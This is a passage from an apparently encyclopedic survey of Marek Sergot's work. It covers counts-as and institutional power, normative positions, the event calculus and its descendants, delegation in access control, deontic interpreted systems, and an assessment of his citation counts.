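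Not everyone accepted the analysis. Repplinger called the argument about exceptions "somewhat shaky", without explaining why, and doubted the claim that adding time does not solve the problem. Another objection is that the Hansson–Lewis logics always make it true that, given a killing, there ought to be a killing. Prakken and Sergot replied that this means only that the best worlds with a killing are worlds with a killing. The reply is sound, but it gives "ought" a rather different meaning from the one a legislator intends. Pigozzi and van der Torre raise a more practical difficulty. A fence, unlike a murder, can be undone, but a ranking of situations does not tell the owner whether to remove the fence or paint it.

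### Power without permission

Some institutional rules set out obligations and permissions, while others determine whose acts have an effect. In "A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power" (1996), Jones and Sergot analysed the second kind with a conditional written *A* ⇒ₛ *B*, which means that *A* counts as *B* in institution *s*. For example, when a priest pronounces a couple married, that counts in his church as their becoming married. The philosopher John Searle had already described institutions in terms of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C".

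The conditional obeys a few principles:

- If *A* counts as *B* and *A* counts as *C*, then *A* counts as *B* and *C* together.
- If *A* counts as *C* and *B* counts as *C*, then "*A* or *B*" counts as *C*.
- The links form chains. If signing a form counts as placing an order, and placing an order counts as accepting the seller's terms, then signing the form counts as accepting them.
- If *A* counts as *B* in *s*, then it is a constraint of *s* that if *A*, then *B*. When *A* happens, *B* holds as far as *s* is concerned.

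The last principle limits the result to the institution, so a state may refuse to recognise a marriage that a church recognises. Roughly, a person has the institutional power to create a fact if one of their acts counts as creating it.

Kakas and colleagues use the example of a priest who has the power to marry a couple but is not permitted to. If he performs a wedding that his bishop has forbidden, the couple are married, but he has broken a rule. If a layman says the same words, he may break no rule, but the couple are not married. A logic with only obligation and permission can represent the priest's offence but not why the marriage is valid. Kakas and colleagues, who include Jones himself, call the 1996 paper the first analysis of counts-as in modal logic, the logic of necessity and similar notions.

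Jones and Sergot combined their conditional with a logic of agency that represents an action only as a relation between an agent and the state of affairs he brings about. Governatori and Rotolo kept this approach in their work on institutional power because it is flexible, but the formula leaves out what the agent did. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard offer an alternative in which actions change which statements are true. They distinguish causing from counting as. Pressing a switch causes a light to come on, whereas raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and only if the person has the role of bidder. Their logic includes roles explicitly, which makes it easier to see where a power comes from.

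### Normative positions

Sergot and Jones also studied what people mean when they say that someone has a right. Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl had approached this by listing every possible combination of permissions and obligations. For example, a person can bring it about that a gate is shut, bring it about that it is not shut, or do neither. The rules may or may not permit each of these, which makes eight combinations. Standard deontic logic excludes the one that permits nothing, which leaves seven normative positions for one person and one state of affairs.

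With two people there are nine pairs of conduct. Two of these are impossible, because one person cannot ensure that the gate is shut while the other ensures that it is not. The remaining seven pairs give 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions. Sergot generalised the theory to any number of agents and states of affairs. Listing the positions by hand soon becomes impractical, so he also worked out how to automate it. In 2001 he published Norman-G, a program that helps an analyst find out which position a set of rules leaves people in. Someone drafting rules for access to a patient's records could use such an analysis to spot a combination of permissions that the draft leaves undecided.

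### What multi-agent researchers took up

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems adopted the idea that agents can break norms. In the book from the 2012 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar, Tina Balke and six co-authors explain that norms belong to social reality and do not physically constrain what individuals do. Pigozzi and van der Torre likewise define normative multi-agent systems as ones in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms. They also ask what an agent ought to do if it cannot assume that the others will comply, a problem that hardly arises when there is only one agent.

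Sergot was only one source of this idea. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum also used deontic logic for "soft" constraints on information systems, which should ideally hold but which users can violate. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa had founded the DEON workshops, and their influence on the field is hard to separate from Sergot's.

The distinction between power and permission is easier to trace to Jones and Sergot, and it directly affects design. In an electronic auction, any program that can send a message is physically able to attempt a bid. If the program has no power to bid, the auction software should ignore the message. If it has the power but not the permission, perhaps because it belongs to the seller, the bid stands and the seller may face a penalty. A design that treats both cases as "not allowed" cannot produce these different outcomes.

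Pigozzi and van der Torre include counts-as rules among fifteen challenges for the logic of multi-agent systems, but designers of such systems did not always use the 1996 analysis. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (2012), Jones, Artikis and Pitt insist that any reasonably comprehensive model must include institutional power as well as obligation and permission. They criticise a 2010 model by Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles, in which a power is essentially a list of conditions identifying who holds it. For example, a professor may have the power to oblige a student to write a conference paper. The model identifies the professor, but what exercising the power means is explained only in the English description.

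Jones and colleagues were defending an approach that Jones had helped to create, and some programs may need only a simple list. They accepted simplification, since a computer often cannot handle the full theory, but they wanted designers to start from a precise account of power and so know what they were leaving out.

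## Who carried his ideas on, and how widely are his papers cited?

Alexander Artikis, who wrote that article with Jones and Pitt, had spent much of the previous decade combining institutional power with the event calculus, an older idea of Sergot's. Kowalski and Sergot (1986) introduced this way of reasoning about time in *A logic-based calculus of events*, and it has probably been used more widely than anything else Sergot worked on.

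### The event calculus

The event calculus works out what is true at a given time from a record of what has happened. Kowalski and Sergot wrote it as a logic program, with stories and database updates in mind. In its simplest modern form it has one core rule. A fact holds at a given time if:

- an event happened before that time,
- the event started the fact, and
- no event in between has ended it.

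The programmer adds rules about which events start and end which facts, and then a list of actual events. Suppose a university has three entries for Anna:

1. In 2018 it hires her as a lecturer, which starts the fact that she is a lecturer.
2. In 2021 it promotes her, which ends that fact and starts the fact that she is a professor.
3. In 2024 she resigns, which ends whatever post she holds.

For a query about 2020, the program finds the hiring and no later event that ended the lectureship by 2020, so it concludes that Anna was a lecturer. For 2022 it concludes that she was a professor, and for 2025 that she has no post. Because the third condition of the core rule uses negation as failure, the program will keep treating Anna as a professor until somebody enters her resignation.

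The older situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, represents the world as a series of situations, each the result of an action. It therefore runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Anna's promotion does not change her address or anyone else's job, but a reasoner has to carry those facts over into the next situation. In the event calculus, a fact lasts until an event ends it. Kakas and colleagues say that this "arguably avoided some aspects" of the problem. They also think the event calculus made it easier to represent simultaneous events and events whose order is only partly known.

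Other researchers soon adapted the calculus, mostly for work unrelated to law or norms. In 1988 Kave Eshghi used it for planning, having a program look for hypothetical actions that would produce a desired result. Murray Shanahan and Rob Miller extended it in the 1990s, and versions now cover gradual change, delayed effects and actions with uncertain outcomes. Michiel van Lambalgen and Fritz Hamm used it to analyse tense in natural language. In *A Logic-Based, Reactive Calculus of Events* (2010), Chesani, Mello and colleagues proposed a version that can check a system's behaviour as events come in while keeping a firm logical basis.

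### Agent societies as running programs

Artikis revived the use of the event calculus for norms as part of ALFEBIITE, a European research project funded under an EU initiative launched in 1999. The project brought together computer scientists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and lawyers, and its researchers included Sergot, Jones, Pitt and Alessio Lomuscio.

One problem it addressed came from an industry standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which first met in 1996, wanted programs from different companies to work together. Its standard defined the meaning of messages by the beliefs and intentions of the programs sending them, and left out the idea that one act can count as another. In one of its protocols, a program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first program accepts a bid, but it was unclear which of these messages created a contract. Under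 UK law the answer can depend on when someone signed, posted, delivered or opened a document, so programs that assume different answers may disagree about whether they have a contract.

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt wrote specifications that settle such questions from the point of view of an outside observer, who sees what agents do but not what they think. The specifications distinguish physical ability, institutional power and permission. Because the event calculus is a logic program, a computer can run the specifications and track all three as events occur.

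Suppose some programs form a committee and vote on how to share computing time. The rules might work like this:

- When the chair opens a ballot, each member acquires the power to vote.
- When a member votes, that member loses the power to vote again.
- When the chair closes the ballot, everyone else loses the power too, and the chair acquires an obligation to declare the result that the votes support.

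A member can still send a second vote, but it has no effect. If the chair declares the wrong side the winner, the declaration stands until someone successfully challenges it, because the chair had the power to make it, but the chair has violated an obligation. A designer can run such a program on an invented series of messages before anyone builds the real system, and members can later use the same program to check their current powers and obligations.

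The group wrote specifications of this kind for voting, argumentation, online purchases and the control of a shared resource. Their argumentation protocol specification appeared at ICAIL in 2003, and a longer version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007, so this work reached both fields that had taken up Sergot's earlier papers.

In 2012 Artikis, working without Sergot, extended the framework to societies that change their own rules while running. The designer first decides which rules can be changed, which in the committee might be the majority required and the time allowed for voting. Members can then interrupt ordinary business to start a second procedure, such as a vote or a debate, on changing one of these rules. They can start a third procedure to change the rules of the second, and so on. The program can reject a proposed set of rules that differs too much from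 the current one. This favours gradual reform, which may be unhelpful in an emergency. Pitt, Artikis and others later added principles from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water.

ALFEBIITE had mixed results. Its planned logical framework for ethical behaviour was never complete, and its final collected volume was never published, although researchers often cite it.

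### Recognising events as they happen

From 2010 Artikis and Sergot worked with Georgios Paliouras to apply the event calculus to a different task, recognising activities in streams of data. For example, software might label what each person in a security video is doing at each moment, such as walking or standing still. A rule can say that a meeting starts when two people stand close together and ends when one of them walks away. The core rule then gives the times when the meeting was going on, just as it gave the times when Anna was a lecturer.

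A program that searches the entire history for every question gets slower as the history grows, and a camera adds to it constantly. To address this, the three men presented the Run-Time Event Calculus in 2012. It stores the periods it has already worked out and, at each update, looks only at events within a recent window. Because data may arrive late or need correcting, the window has to be long enough to allow for delays, but a longer window means more work at every update.

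Real data is also unreliable, and software may mistake a person standing still for one walking slowly. Anastasios Skarlatidis, Artikis and others published versions in 2015 that attach probabilities to events and conclusions. A program can then report that a meeting is probably taking place and lower the probability as contrary evidence comes in.

This branch of the work draws heavily on Sergot's logic but little on his interest in norms, because analysing the video does not require representing anyone's obligations. Researchers also used the run-time version to specify agent societies, which brought the two lines of work back together.

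### Craven and nC+

The event calculus tracks events that have happened. For designers who need to know everything that *could* happen, Robert Craven and Sergot used C+, an action language by Enrico Giunchiglia and four others. A description in C+ defines a graph in which each point is a possible state of the system and each arrow is a possible step from one state to the next.

In a 2004 technical report, Sergot extended C+ to cover norms and institutions. The extension, first called (C+)++ and later nC+, colours every state and every step green if it is acceptable and red if it is not. A green step from a green state must lead to another green state.

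Suppose two robots must not occupy a warehouse corridor together. Any state with both inside is red, and so is any step that leads there from a green state. If both enter at the same moment, the step's colour does not show which robot was at fault. Craven and Sergot dealt with this in 2008 by giving each agent's part in a step, which they called its strand, its own colour. If robot A has priority, A's strand is green and B's is red.

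This matters to a designer because a system can end up in a bad state without any individual doing wrong, and then the rules for individuals need changing. Other agents' actions can also make it impossible for an agent to comply. Craven's 2006 doctoral thesis at the University of London was about ways of executing C+.

### Sadighi and the right to give rights

Babak Sadighi Firozabadi applied the distinction between power and permission to computer security. A hospital's IT manager may need to decide which doctors can read patients' records but should not read them herself. If a system lets people pass on only the rights they have, she must have access to the records before she can give it to others. Sadighi and Sergot, at first with Olav Bandmann, separated the permission to use something from the authority to create permissions.

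They expressed both as certificates. The manager might issue one authorising the head of a ward to admit doctors, and the ward head might then issue one to a particular doctor. When the doctor asks for a record, a logic program called the privilege calculus checks whether the chain of certificates leads back to someone with original authority. In 2003 they added ways of revoking certificates. If the manager withdraws the ward head's authority, the hospital has to decide whether doctors who already have access should lose it too.

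With Erik Rissanen, they also considered cases in which the rules turn out to be wrong. For example, a doctor may urgently need an unconscious patient's records but have no access to them. Their 2004 extension lets some users override a refusal, and uses the structure of delegated authority to find someone who can review the decision afterwards. This directly applies the idea that people should be able to violate a norm, since a system that made every violation impossible would keep the doctor from seeing the records.

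From 2002 Sadighi and Sergot also studied organisations that agree to share resources but keep control of their own computers. Permission is too weak here, because it only means that the user does nothing wrong by gaining access. They proposed entitlement, under which the owner is also obliged to provide access. The owner can still refuse, but doing so breaches the agreement. Kakas and colleagues describe entitlement as a strong form of permission. They add that the event calculus also influenced security research, including status-based access control, which Sergot developed with Steve Barker and Duminda Wijesekera in 2008.

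### Lomuscio and checking what agents know

Lomuscio and Sergot connected violation with knowledge. Computer scientists already used interpreted systems, in which an agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the current one. In *Deontic interpreted systems*, published in *Studia Logica* in 2003, Lomuscio and Sergot divided each agent's states into those where it is working correctly and those where it is not.

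They tested the idea on the bit transmission problem, in which a sender has to get a bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, which the receiver sends only after the bit has arrived. Once the sender gets the acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

If the receiver is faulty and may send an acknowledgement without having received anything, the sender can no longer know from the acknowledgement that the bit arrived, because in some of the states it cannot rule out, the bit never did. But if the sender considers only the states in which the receiver is working correctly, it can again conclude that the bit arrived. Lomuscio and Sergot introduced an operator for this kind of knowledge, which depends on an assumption that some other agent is doing what it should, as most practical knowledge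 in a network does.

According to Kakas and colleagues, the analysis covers both an agent that fails to do what it should and one that does something it is not permitted to do. The "obligation" is fairly thin, since it is only a label on some states and does not include who imposed the duty or what should follow a violation. The advantage is that a computer can check it with a model checker, which explores the possible states of a system and tests whether a given statement is true in them. Lomuscio, Franco Raimondi and Sergot published a first step towards model checking for interpreted systems in 2003, and in 2007 Lomuscio, Sergot and two other researchers applied such methods to combinations of web services.

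### Students and collaborators

*Logic Programs, Norms and Action* (Artikis, Craven and colleagues, 2012) is a festschrift of 21 chapters for Sergot's sixtieth birthday. Its five editors, Artikis, Craven, Sadighi, Nihan Kesim Çiçekli and Kostas Stathis, had all written papers with him. Imperial College London's list of his publications includes joint papers with four of them, and Kakas and colleagues cite one with Stathis. Sergot continued to form new collaborations. With Kulicki and Trypuz, for example, he modelled how an obligation arises when several agents are involved (*Who is obliged when many are involved?*, 2021).

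| Collaborator | Work with Sergot |
|---|---|
| Nihan Kesim Çiçekli | A way of representing database objects that change over time (1996) |
| Kostas Stathis | Interactive software treated as a game between user and computer (1996) |
| Aspassia Daskalopulu | A program that helps assemble contracts while respecting constraints (1995) |
| Andrew Farrell | The event calculus used to track the obligations in a contract (2004–05) |

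Some of these people worked with Sergot early in their careers, but co-writing a paper with him or editing a festschrift for his birthday does not prove that he supervised them. For example, Pitt co-wrote every paper by Artikis and Sergot on Imperial's list up to 2009, so on this evidence Pitt could have guided the work just as much as Sergot. Lomuscio was a member of Sergot's department by 2012 and helped write the survey of Sergot's work in the festschrift.

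### What the citation counts show

The event calculus is by far the most cited of the Sergot works whose citation counts appear below. The counts come from two sources with different counting methods. The two largest are from Academic Influence's *Robert A. Kowalski*, an undated profile of Sergot's co-author. The rest are from Rankless's *Marek Sergot* (2026), which uses the bibliographic database OpenAlex and includes a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited.

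| Work | Citations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The event calculus (1986) | 1,297 | Academic Influence |
| The British Nationality Act program (1986) | 583 | Academic Influence |
| Jones and Sergot's chapter on law and computer systems (1993) | 131 | Rankless |
| Query-the-user (1983) | 34 | Rankless |
| The argumentation protocol, with Artikis and Pitt (2007) | 17 | Rankless |
| Agent strands in nC+, with Craven (2008) | 17 | Rankless |

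The two sets of figures are not comparable, but the differences within each set are large enough to be meaningful. The event calculus has more than twice as many citations as the nationality program, although the program is better known in AI and Law. In the Rankless set, the papers with Artikis and Craven are cited much less than the chapter with Jones. This comparison slightly favors the chapter, which appeared more than a decade earlier and reprints most of two earlier papers.

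His citation totals are less reliable. Rankless lists 74 papers by Sergot, with about 2,000 citations by its stricter count and 4,700 in all. An earlier profile listed 57 papers and 1,800 citations by the stricter count. Some of the increase may come from new work, but much of it probably comes from changes in which papers the database assigns to him. The current profile's summary names Andrew Jones twice among his co-authors and omits Kowalski, although the profile lists two papers that Kowalski and Sergot wrote together. The totals also include his bioinformatics research, such as papers on proteins in liver cancer, which has no bearing on his influence on law or multi-agent systems.

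Even an accurate count would give every citation equal weight. A researcher who builds on the event calculus adds one citation, and so does someone who lists it among five alternatives or, like Philip Leith, writes an article attacking one of Sergot's projects. Practical influence may produce no citations, since a government department that runs its benefit rules on software descended from legal logic programming has no reason to cite the research.

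Citation counts also leave out ideas that Sergot never published. Kakas and colleagues write that he often held back essentially finished papers because he wanted, for example, to connect them with some obscure earlier work or test them with another implementation. He presented this material in talks, and they say that other authors borrowed ideas from it, which often lost much of their appeal when published. They don't say which ideas were borrowed or who borrowed them. This account comes from friends writing for his birthday, but several of them had worked with him for decades and would have seen the drafts.
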